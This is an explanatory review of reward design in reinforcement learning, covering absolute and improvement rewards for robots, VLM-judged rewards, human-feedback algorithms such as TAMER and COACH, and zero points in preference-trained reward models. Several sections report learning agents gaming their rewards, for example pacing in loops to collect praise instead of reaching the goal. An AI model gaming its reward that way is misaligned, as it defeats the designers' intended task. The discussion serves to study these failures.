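Many robots learn from a mixture of absolute and improvement rewards. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) trained a riderless bicycle robot that can jump onto tables. They rewarded it both for being close to a target point on the ground and for moving towards it. In simulation, they placed the robot inside a ring-shaped obstacle with the target outside, and raised the ring whenever the robot succeeded. The robot learned to jump without a reward for jumping. On the physical robot, a single policy succeeded in 94% of jumps onto tables 75 centimetres and 1 metre high. The results cannot show how much each of the two rewards contributed.

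The absolute part of the mixture discourages the robot from breaking physical limits even after it has reached its destination. Fahmi and colleagues end an episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit, such as a maximum torque. Since the average reward per step is positive, the robot then loses the reward it would have received in the remaining steps. Under a pure progress reward, a robot balancing at its destination would lose nothing if the episode ended, because it makes no further progress.

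A reward given at every time step can also encourage inaction. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) gives a robot an "alive" reward for each time step it stays up, but cuts this reward to a tenth until the robot has kicked the ball, because otherwise the robot could do well by standing still.

The same robot has an improvement reward for balance. Most of its absolute rewards follow a bell-shaped curve, exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error and σ sets the width of the curve. With σ = 1, the reward is 0.37 at an error of 1 but only 0.0001 at an error of 3. As the robot starts to fall, these rewards flatten out, and the alive reward is constant, so neither shows whether the robot is recovering. The designers therefore added potential-based shaping with a different score, which depends on where the robot would have to step to come to a stop. Taking differences of the bell-shaped rewards would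 not have helped, because the difference between two values near zero is also near zero.

### The same rewards in two forms

These designs show that both kinds of reward can work, but they do not compare the two. Jeon and colleagues compared them in a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds using ten leg joints. The main reward depended on how well the robot followed the commands, and there were penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling.

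They then added three shaping terms to keep the body upright, its height near 0.6 metres, and its legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. One version of the robot received these terms as absolute rewards, another received them as improvement rewards, and a third received only the main reward.

Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots learning in parallel, and compared them on the main reward alone. All three versions reached similar performance, though the improvement version was slightly better and learned slightly faster. Its variance between runs was also lower, at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the absolute version and 2.025 without shaping.

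The main reward did not capture everything that mattered. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this, although the absolute version finished with a slightly lower main reward than the version without shaping. The absolute version kept closer to the designers' suggestions than the improvement version, with an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, compared with 0.639 metres. Because the target was a hand-picked guess, a robot rewarded for improvement may find a better height, which a robot rewarded for matching the target will not.

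The absolute and improvement terms differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues added the terms one at a time and varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights, the absolute terms made the robot neglect the main reward. The upright term was the most harmful, because a running robot has to lean into turns. The improvement terms gave good results across most of the range. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of the improvement form is easier tuning, and recommend using it wherever possible.

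They attribute the robustness to the shaping theorem and to improvement rewards settling around zero as training goes on. The experimental settings may also explain part of it, though this goes beyond their argument. With their discount factors, as noted earlier, an improvement term acts over a long run like an absolute term with 1% of the weight. Applying this to the weights they tested gives the following ranges.

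| Shaping term | Absolute weights tested | Improvement weights tested | Equivalent absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright body | 0.5 to 50 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Height | 0.2 to 20 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Leg position | 0.1 to 10 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

The range of absolute weights and the range equivalent to the improvement weights meet at only one point, for leg position. For the upright body, even the strongest improvement term was equivalent to only a fifth of the weakest absolute term. Some of the robustness may therefore come from testing very weak incentives against strong ones, since a tiny incentive multiplied by ten is still small. A fairer test would include absolute terms at a hundredth of the improvement weights.

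This calculation can explain only part of the result. It concerns which policy is best in the long run, but real training runs include falls, and the learner may never find the best policy. The improvement terms also corrected the robot's legs even though their equivalent weights were small. They may have helped as a potential does, by clearly signalling at each step which movements were promising.

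Designers who follow the recommendation should also consider the length of the time step. The robot made 100 decisions per second. At 200 per second, its posture would change about half as much between decisions, so each improvement reward would be about half as large, while each absolute reward would stay the same size. Jeon and colleagues mention this dependence as a question for later work.

### A ring with no consistent score

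In all these examples, a designer could write down a formula for quality. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study tasks for which that is hard, such as milking a cow in the video game Minecraft. They use a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, to judge which of two images from the agent's past experience is closer to a goal stated in words.

The judgements train two reward models. The absolute model gives each image a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the judge's choices:

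probability that image A beats image B = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The relative model takes both images and predicts which is better, without scoring either one. While the agent learns, this model compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The agent earns +1 if the model predicts an improvement, −1 if it predicts a setback, and 0 if the prediction is uncertain. To reduce errors, the model compares each pair in both orders, and the two predictions must agree. The agent's final reward weights the two models equally.

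In a simple task called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. An agent with the relative reward learned to do this, while one with the absolute reward failed.

Four points on the ring, north, east, south and west, are enough to show why. If every clockwise move is progress, east must score higher than north, south higher than east, west higher than south, and north higher than west. North would then have to score higher than itself, which is impossible. If the judge favours the clockwise image equally often in each neighbouring pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal.

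Giving the states unequal scores wouldn't solve the problem either. A clockwise lap and an anticlockwise lap pass through the same states, so they earn the same total, and the agent would earn more by staying in the state with the highest score. Rewarding the difference between scores also fails, because the differences around the ring sum to zero. The relative model avoids this problem because its judgements do not have to come from a score for each state, so it can rate all four clockwise moves as improvements.

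A score can work if the state contains more than the agent's position. A designer could add a lap counter and score the total distance travelled clockwise, much as a racing reward tracks the next gate. But a single image of the ring doesn't show how many laps the agent has completed.

Because the relative model can reward loops, it can also reward useless ones. An agent might move away from its goal so slowly that no comparison over 16 steps detects the change, then return quickly and collect a series of +1 rewards. This weakness is theoretical, and the experiments do not establish how often it matters in practice.

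Chen and colleagues tested their combined reward on ten tasks. On six simpler ones, such as balancing a pole or opening a drawer, it succeeded every time, but so did RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains only an absolute reward from the same kind of judgements. The two methods' results differed on the other four tasks, which were in Minecraft. The table gives average success rates with standard errors, and includes a hand-written reward that uses information from inside the game.

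| Task | Combined reward | Absolute reward (RL-VLM-F) | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.99 ± 0.04 |
| Milk Cow | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.32 | 0.38 ± 0.15 |
| Shear Sheep | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.38 | 0.67 ± 0.25 |
| Hunt Cow | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.58 ± 0.33 |

The combined reward beat the absolute method on all four tasks, and its results varied much less. But each figure comes from three training runs, with five test episodes at the best point of each run. All four gaps are within 1.5 standard errors of the absolute method's result. The two methods also used different neural networks to process the images, so the relative reward may not account for the whole difference.

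A more direct comparison varied only the balance between the two rewards. The absolute reward alone did well on tasks with a clear overall measure of progress, and the relative reward alone helped more on long or visually ambiguous tasks. Using both was best or nearly best on most tasks.

Subtracting one absolute score from another was a poor substitute for the relative model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unreliable scores. If the scores were fixed, their errors would largely cancel over an episode, as the examiner's errors did, but the absolute model keeps changing as it trains on new experience. When Chen and colleagues rated one expert demonstration with versions of both models from two stages of training, the absolute scores differed substantially between stages, while the running total of relative rewards was more consistent.

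Chen and colleagues also note that their method sometimes beats hand-written rewards, most clearly on Milk Cow. However, the hand-written rewards for three of the four Minecraft tasks include this term:

0.1 × max(previous distance to the animal − current distance, 0)

An agent earns this reward for approaching the animal and loses nothing for backing away, the same flaw as in the bicycle reward. Success earns 10, as much as 100 units of approach, so the agent may have had little incentive to pace back and forth. Still, the Milk Cow result is weak evidence against hand-written progress rewards that also penalize retreat.

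## What human trainers reward, and how algorithms read it

A designer fixes a formula for progress before training starts, and it scores the same move the same way throughout. A person who watches the learner and presses a button for "good" or "bad" may be less consistent. Researchers call feedback policy-dependent when a trainer's response to an action varies with how well the learner has been doing. Such feedback can mislead an algorithm that assumes every action has a fixed score.

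### One detour, three reactions

MacGlashan and colleagues tested for this by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The instructions told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed what that meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

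After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels running from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing at zero, to praise and treats. The feedback did not affect the dog's behavior, which was scripted. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as the instructions had described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same in all three groups and only the dog's history differed.

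| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and to scold it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from the "alright" and "good" groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trainers are kinder to a step that improves on a poor record, but it doesn't show that they punish a decline more than a failure to improve. The labels complicate this, since some participants may simply have gone easy on a dog that the instructions had called bad.

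### What the advantage predicts

Three teaching strategies, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, depend on what the learner currently does:

- Diminishing returns means giving less and less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it.
- Differential feedback means matching the size of the praise or scolding to the size of the improvement or decline.
- Policy shaping means praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then scolding it once the learner can do better.

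The advantage reproduces all three. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the short route 10. If the learner nearly always takes one route, the value of the starting state is roughly what that route is worth. Subtracting it from the worth of each route gives these advantages:

| Learner's habit | Crossing the green | Detour | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the green | 0 | +5 | +10 |
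| Detour | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Short route | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer praises a dog for taking the detour if it usually crosses the green, but scolds it for the same detour if it usually takes the short route. This is called policy shaping. Under differential feedback, a dog that usually crosses the green earns twice as much for the short route as for the detour, because the short route is twice the improvement. Praise for the short route also fades as the dog adopts it. If the dog takes the short route with probability p and otherwise crosses the green, the state value is 10p, so the advantage of the short route is 10(1 − p), which falls from 5 when p is 0.5 to 1 when p is 0.9.

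The dog experiment only partly fits this model. The advantage correctly predicts praise for the bad dog's detour and scolding for the good dog's. It predicts zero for the alright dog, which was doing what it always did, but that group's mean was significantly below zero and the lowest of the three. Perhaps participants had already scolded the detour twice and expected the dog to respond. Their baseline would then have been the behaviour they had asked for rather than the dog's past behaviour.

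### Praise for going in circles

A complete set of one person's judgements amounts to a reward function, which researchers can check for positive cycles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) collected such sets with a garden-path task. A dog starts in the lower left corner of a three-by-three grid and must reach a house in the upper right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden. Thirty-nine people each judged all 24 possible moves on the grid. A different dog made each move, so no dog had a history.

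The researchers were interested in a loop that goes up, up and right along the path, then down and down through the garden, and left to the start. Four of its six steps look correct, including the step out of the garden, and two look wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, with praise at 0.5 and scolding at −0.5, one lap earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The actual feedback averaged +1.20 per lap and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. For a lap to have a negative total, a trainer who praised every correct step equally would have had to scold more than twice as strongly as they praised.

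Seventeen of the trainers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any permitted square, even if it was walking away from the house. In effect, they gave an absolute reward for being on the path, so a dog could maximise its reward by walking back and forth there without being punished. Confusion about the task doesn't explain this well, because 12 of these 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described the goal beforehand.

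People might behave differently when they teach one dog over time, so Ho and colleagues had 37 other people train a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, and went round the loop on day eight. The reward for the lap averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers. Praise for correct steps had declined by then but was still clearly positive.

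*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported a longer version in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before the loop. The lap now earned 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, while correct steps before the last one still earned about 0.43.

If the trainers' feedback had exactly matched the advantage, those correct steps would have received nothing once the dog had mastered them, and the wrong ones would have received scoldings, making the lap's total negative. The trainers' feedback changed in the direction that the advantage predicts, but far more slowly. Fatigue may also have contributed to the decline. MacGlashan and colleagues raise it as a possible explanation for the tapering in earlier studies.

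To give feedback like an advantage, a trainer has to know how well the learner usually does, and people seem able to judge this. The 2019 article reports that in the eight-day experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, while their ratings of its improvement since the day before had a correlation of 0.44 with the true change. The 2015 paper reported 0.85 for improvement in the same experiment, so the size of the gap appears to depend on the analysis.

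### Incentives or messages

If a dog can collect praise by walking in circles, that is a problem for a trainer who offers praise as an incentive, but not for one who means "that step was right", provided the dog takes praise as information. The 2019 study examined which of these two ways people use praise.

People might naturally use praise and scolding as messages but biscuits and shocks as incentives. To test this, the researchers gave 40 people a scale with only physical rewards and punishments and another 40 a scale with only verbal ones. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

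In three further experiments, with 180 people each, the learners responded to their trainers. Four of the six algorithms tried to maximise the feedback. The other two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted, and people generally taught these two the whole task. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. Those better at maximising reward tended to be harder to teach. The results changed little when the learner was a four-year-old child, instead of a dog, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

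Simulated teachers successfully taught all six algorithms, including the reward-maximising ones, by punishing steps into the garden or back along the path and rewarding only arrival. Human trainers could have done the same, or at least praised less once they saw the dog pacing, but they reduced their praise no more for reward-maximising learners than for the others.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using reward and punishment as communication. The experiments are convincing about what people do but less convincing about why, because a novice with ten short practice days may not realize that praise is stopping the dog from reaching the door.

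An example of everyday learning in *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) supports the same conclusion. A mentor praises a student called Allen for writing short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing that way after graduating, when the praise has stopped. If Allen had been trying to maximise praise, the habit should eventually have ended, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. Allen instead took the praise as information about good writing, which remains useful without the mentor.

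Learners may also infer the trainer's baseline. The 2019 article describes earlier research by Meyer and others in which people who thought the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Warm praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little.

### The trouble with generous trainers

Trainers also tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than punishment.

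Generous feedback is a problem when the episode ends at a goal. If the agent receives more praise than criticism over some loop of actions, it may get more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing, and the incentive to repeat it grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Knox and Stone ran six experiments on this problem. In each, one program learned to predict the trainer's reward and another chose actions to maximise the predicted return. This let them vary the discount factor and whether the task ended at the goal.

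They began with the car, which must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They took reward models from 19 earlier trainers and had an agent maximise the reward each model predicted, at 15 discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward while performing worse. However, these trainers had originally taught an agent that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that maximised future reward as well.

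In the second experiment, 42 people trained agents live, which removed that doubt. Each agent had one of five discount factors and had to find its way through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Trainers adapted somewhat, and most of those with far-sighted agents punished more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive cycle, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

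One remedy is to set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the agent considers only the feedback for its next action. It then has no incentive to go round in circles to accumulate praise. Knox and Stone found that earlier researchers had generally used much lower discount factors for human feedback than for programmed rewards, and their results support this choice. But the trainer then has to teach each step, because the agent cannot work out a route from praise for reaching the goal.

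The other remedy is to make the task continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and can earn more praise. When the third experiment repeated the grid task in this form, success no longer depended much on the discount factor γ as long as it was below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. This makes sense because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless discounted task, so a trainer who is equally generous about everything does no harm.

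Far-sighted agents also learned more than a fixed list of steps. Knox and Stone started agents that had learned the route from ten different squares outside it. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way to the goal, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

The agents in these grid experiments could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is not possible in a large task. In the fourth experiment, the agent used a more practical algorithm that looked ahead only from its current position, and it did much worse. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar squares look valuable while distant ones kept their initial value of zero, so the agent stayed near the familiar ones. Higher initial values would encourage exploration, but the agent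 might then seem to the trainer to ignore all instruction.

The fifth experiment returned to the car and made its task continuing. This improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 up, but far-sighted agents still did badly. The sixth added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. The continuing task with full recalculation again worked best. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the weaker algorithm did better than the stronger one, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend using short-sighted learning in practice and studying far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

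### TAMER: a fixed score for each action

TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", is the best-known short-sighted method. Knox and Stone used part of it to build their reward models. The full algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent acts while a person watches and gives positive or negative feedback.
2. Because people take a moment to react, the program divides each piece of feedback among the agent's recent actions.
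3. It trains a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the feedback H for action a in state s, typically by minimising the sum of [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]².
4. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain that this assumes the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and gives feedback roughly equal to the action value Q under that policy. Because the trainer has already taken the future into account, the agent doesn't have to. An action's score also depends only on how good the action is, whatever the learner has been doing.

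Policy-dependent feedback violates this assumption. Suppose the dog that started by crossing the green squares receives exactly the advantages in the table as feedback. The detour first earns 5, so TAMER adopts it. As the detour becomes a habit, the praise fades to zero, and the detour's predicted score falls. The short route then earns 5 and becomes the habit, and its score falls towards zero in the same way. Crossing the green squares also earned zero when it was the dog's habit, so TAMER now scores the best and the worst route about the same.

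TAMER's designers expected some drift, and their programs give recent feedback more weight. This helps most with actions the agent still takes, and much less with the old scores of actions it has abandoned.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated such unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still for the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a strong signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

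The trainer meant the weak reward as praise, but it had the effect of criticism because it lowered the predicted score for staying. If that score had been 5 and the score for moving forward 3, one reward of 1 could have lowered the score for staying to 2.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the human trainer. After an action a in state s with feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters by

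change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here α sets the size of the step, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that increases this probability fastest. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

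Fading praise therefore doesn't harm COACH. When the dog adopts the short route and its trainer stops commenting, the policy doesn't change. If the TurtleBot receives a single reward for not moving, it becomes more likely to stay still, however many rewards came before.

In theory, COACH also works equally well if the trainer gives action values instead of advantages, because the two differ only by a baseline that cancels out on average. But the feedback must still differ between actions. A trainer who praises the dog equally for walking either way along the path teaches it nothing about which way to go.

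The convergence proof guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve. It also assumes that the feedback matches the advantage on average. To calculate the advantage, a trainer would need to know the probability of each of the learner's actions, but in practice can only estimate these probabilities by watching the learner.

Real trainers are also slow to respond and often give no feedback. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH assigned each piece of feedback to the action taken six steps, or about a fifth of a second, earlier. It kept an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions whose weights shrink by a factor of λ at every step. Feedback changes the probability of each action in the trace in proportion to that action's weight.

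The trainer had buttons for −1, +1 and +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action took nearly four minutes to lose half its weight. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, pressing +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, including following the ball and backing away when it was near. With TAMER it learned only the three that did not build one skill on another. It did not learn to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while the trainer was teaching it about the cylinder. It also did not learn to approach the cylinder by first following the ball there. TAMER has no way to reward such a long sequence of actions at once.

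These results are more a demonstration than a fair comparison. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used strategies that suit it. The ball-and-cylinder test was designed to expose the flaw in TAMER, so it shows that the flaw exists but not how often ordinary users would run into it.

A later version uses a neural network that learns directly from images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) taught an agent tasks in the video game Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Their program stores short stretches of experience that end in feedback and learns from them repeatedly to get more out of each comment. It corrects for changes in the agent's action probabilities since the experience was stored, but not for changes in the trainer's standard. A "good" from the first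 minute therefore still counts as praise in the tenth, when the trainer might scold the agent for the same action. How much this matters presumably depends on how long the program keeps old feedback.

### Three algorithms, three kinds of feedback

A designer usually doesn't know in advance what kind of feedback a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* considers three possibilities. With reward feedback, the trainer scores only the immediate result of each step. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches what they would have done and 0 otherwise. With advantage feedback, the trainer compares the action with the learner's current behaviour.

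The paper criticises the original COACH for ignoring the discount factor, γ. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now and nothing afterwards. The first is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH ranks it higher whatever the value of γ, because it adds up rewards as if γ were 1. The proposed replacement, E-COACH, multiplies feedback by γ once for every step since the episode began and applies it to all earlier actions in the episode, with no further decay for older ones.

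The same update then works for both reward and advantage feedback. If the trainer gives rewards, the update credits each action with its return, the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it. If the trainer gives advantages, the later ones average to zero, so on average the update credits each action only with its own advantage.

The paper compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each algorithm trained ten times for 150 episodes, on feedback that a program generated to match each definition exactly.

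| Feedback | E-COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned the task | Failed | Learned the task |
| Policy | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |
| Advantage | Learned the task | Had difficulty | Learned the task |

TAMER fails with reward feedback because it takes the action with the best immediate score. This method relies on the trainer having considered the future, which this trainer has not done.

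The success of Q-learning with advantage feedback is more surprising, because the algorithm expects a fixed reward. The paper offers no proof that it will always succeed, but the shaping theorem suggests a reason. If R is the task's own reward, the advantage under the learner's policy is

Adv(s, a) = E[R + γV(s′)] − V(s)

This feedback is the task's reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value of each state as the potential. Maximising it leads to the best policy for the task as long as the learner's policy stays the same, but the potential changes whenever the policy does.

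It also follows that exact advantages under a fixed policy cannot give a loop a net positive reward unless the task itself does. The loops in the garden-path experiments are therefore further evidence that human feedback only resembles an advantage. An algorithm that sums that feedback as if it were a reward can fail with real trainers even if it succeeds with simulated ones.

The result for policy feedback also may not hold if the episode ends at the goal. The paper's proof assumes that the agent can keep earning 1 for every correct action forever, so no other behaviour can earn more than the trainer's own policy. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent one step from the goal earns 1 by entering, but it can earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, by repeatedly stepping back for 0 and forward for 1. This is the same garden-path loop, even though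 the trainer has labelled every action correctly. The simulated agents did not fall into it, perhaps because of how the program handled arrival at the goal.

Real trainers don't keep to one definition either. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin and others in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, some mostly punished, and some hardly responded. Silence therefore suggests a mistake if it comes from the first group and a correct action if it comes from the second. A standard algorithm would record a zero in both cases, which matches neither meaning.

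An algorithm can infer each trainer's habits as it learns, but it is simpler to tell trainers how the learner will interpret their feedback. Cederborg and others told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval, and this alone changed what the trainers meant by silence. The agent learned well only if it interpreted silence as its trainer had been told it would.

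## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

A trainer's silence or faint praise is hard to interpret because nobody knows what level of performance the trainer treats as zero. Developers of language models usually avoid this problem by asking people which of two answers is better, then training a reward model to turn the choices into scores. The choices determine only the differences between the scores, although the scores look absolute.

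### From choices to scores

Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chen and colleagues also used for the absolute half of their Minecraft reward. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%.

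Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model in this way to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added an output that produces a single number, and used more than 64,000 human comparisons to reduce the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Widening a correct lead from 1 point to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05. Now add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x:

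[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, because the constant cancels when two responses are compared. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

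Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two answers are "Paris" and "Sydney", both wrong. Another asks for the capital of Canada, and the answers are "Ottawa" and "Ottawa, in Ontario", both right. If 73% of people prefer "Sydney" in the first pair and 73% prefer the longer answer in the second, the preference data for the two pairs are identical. Both columns of scores below fit these data exactly.

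| Answer | One set of scores | Another set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | −6 | 5 |
| Sydney | −5 | 6 |
| Ottawa | 5 | −6 |
| Ottawa, in Ontario | 6 | −5 |

A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. The constant doesn't affect a policy's choice among answers to that prompt, since it applies to all of them. It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, sets a pass mark, or gives an agent a score at every step of a task that can end early.

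### Restoring a zero point

The early remedy was to shift all the scores by the same amount. Stiennon and colleagues did this after training, so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same step with example answers written by its labellers, and explains that it is needed because the loss does not change when all the scores shift equally. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) instead added a penalty during training that pulls scores towards zero, mainly to stop them from fluctuating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean among current remedies.

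Adding a single shift to every score sets the average level but does not change the differences between prompts, so it could not move "Sydney" below "Ottawa" in the second column of the table.

Ratings can do this if the model learns to predict them directly. When training minimises the squared difference between score and rating, adding a constant to a prompt's scores moves them away from the ratings and raises the loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how much this helps. It split the squared error into one part for differences between answers to the same prompt and another for each prompt's average, then trained some models on both parts and others on only the first. Each model scored answers to 1,123 new prompts, and the study kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts.

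With the larger of two model sizes, training on the averages raised the mean human rating of the chosen answers by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The models trained without the averages ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%. They would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that compares answers only within prompts, even though they were the worse choice for this task.

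Reward models trained on pairs can give scores that are useful for comparing answers across prompts, although their training loss does not guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six published reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, and subtracted from each score the average for other answers to the same prompt. This kept every ordering within a prompt but removed most of the information about levels. The chosen answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained on pairs, so their levels must have carried useful information. The same network scores every prompt, so if it learns to favour accuracy within pairs, it will probably score accurate answers higher across prompts too. However, a preliminary test found no benefit from the better selection when the researchers trained another model on the chosen data.

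### What current pipelines do

Developers now use both relative and absolute scores, and they train some reward models on paired comparisons and ratings together. In one common absolute design, a language model judge receives the prompt, a reference answer and the new answer. It scores the new answer from 1 to 10, and a program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses this design as a point of comparison.

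Other pipelines have the judge compare answers during training as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that compares each new answer with a fixed "anchor" answer to the same prompt. The developers also tried scoring each answer separately, but the scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range, which made good answers hard to distinguish from bad ones. When they based the reward on how strongly the judge preferred an answer instead of on a plain verdict, tiny or non-existent differences in quality earned nearly the maximum reward.

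*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a similar ranking from training a 235-billion-parameter model. Replacing a conventional reward model with a judge that scored each answer against written criteria helped modestly, and having the judge compare answers using those criteria helped more.

An anchor provides a rough zero point, since an answer either beats it or does not, but beating a poor anchor is weak evidence that an answer is good. Comparing the new answers only with one another removes this zero point. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt and rewards it with the fraction of comparisons it wins. If there are no ties, the rewards in every group average one half, whether the answers are all excellent or all useless.

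### Asking people for ratings

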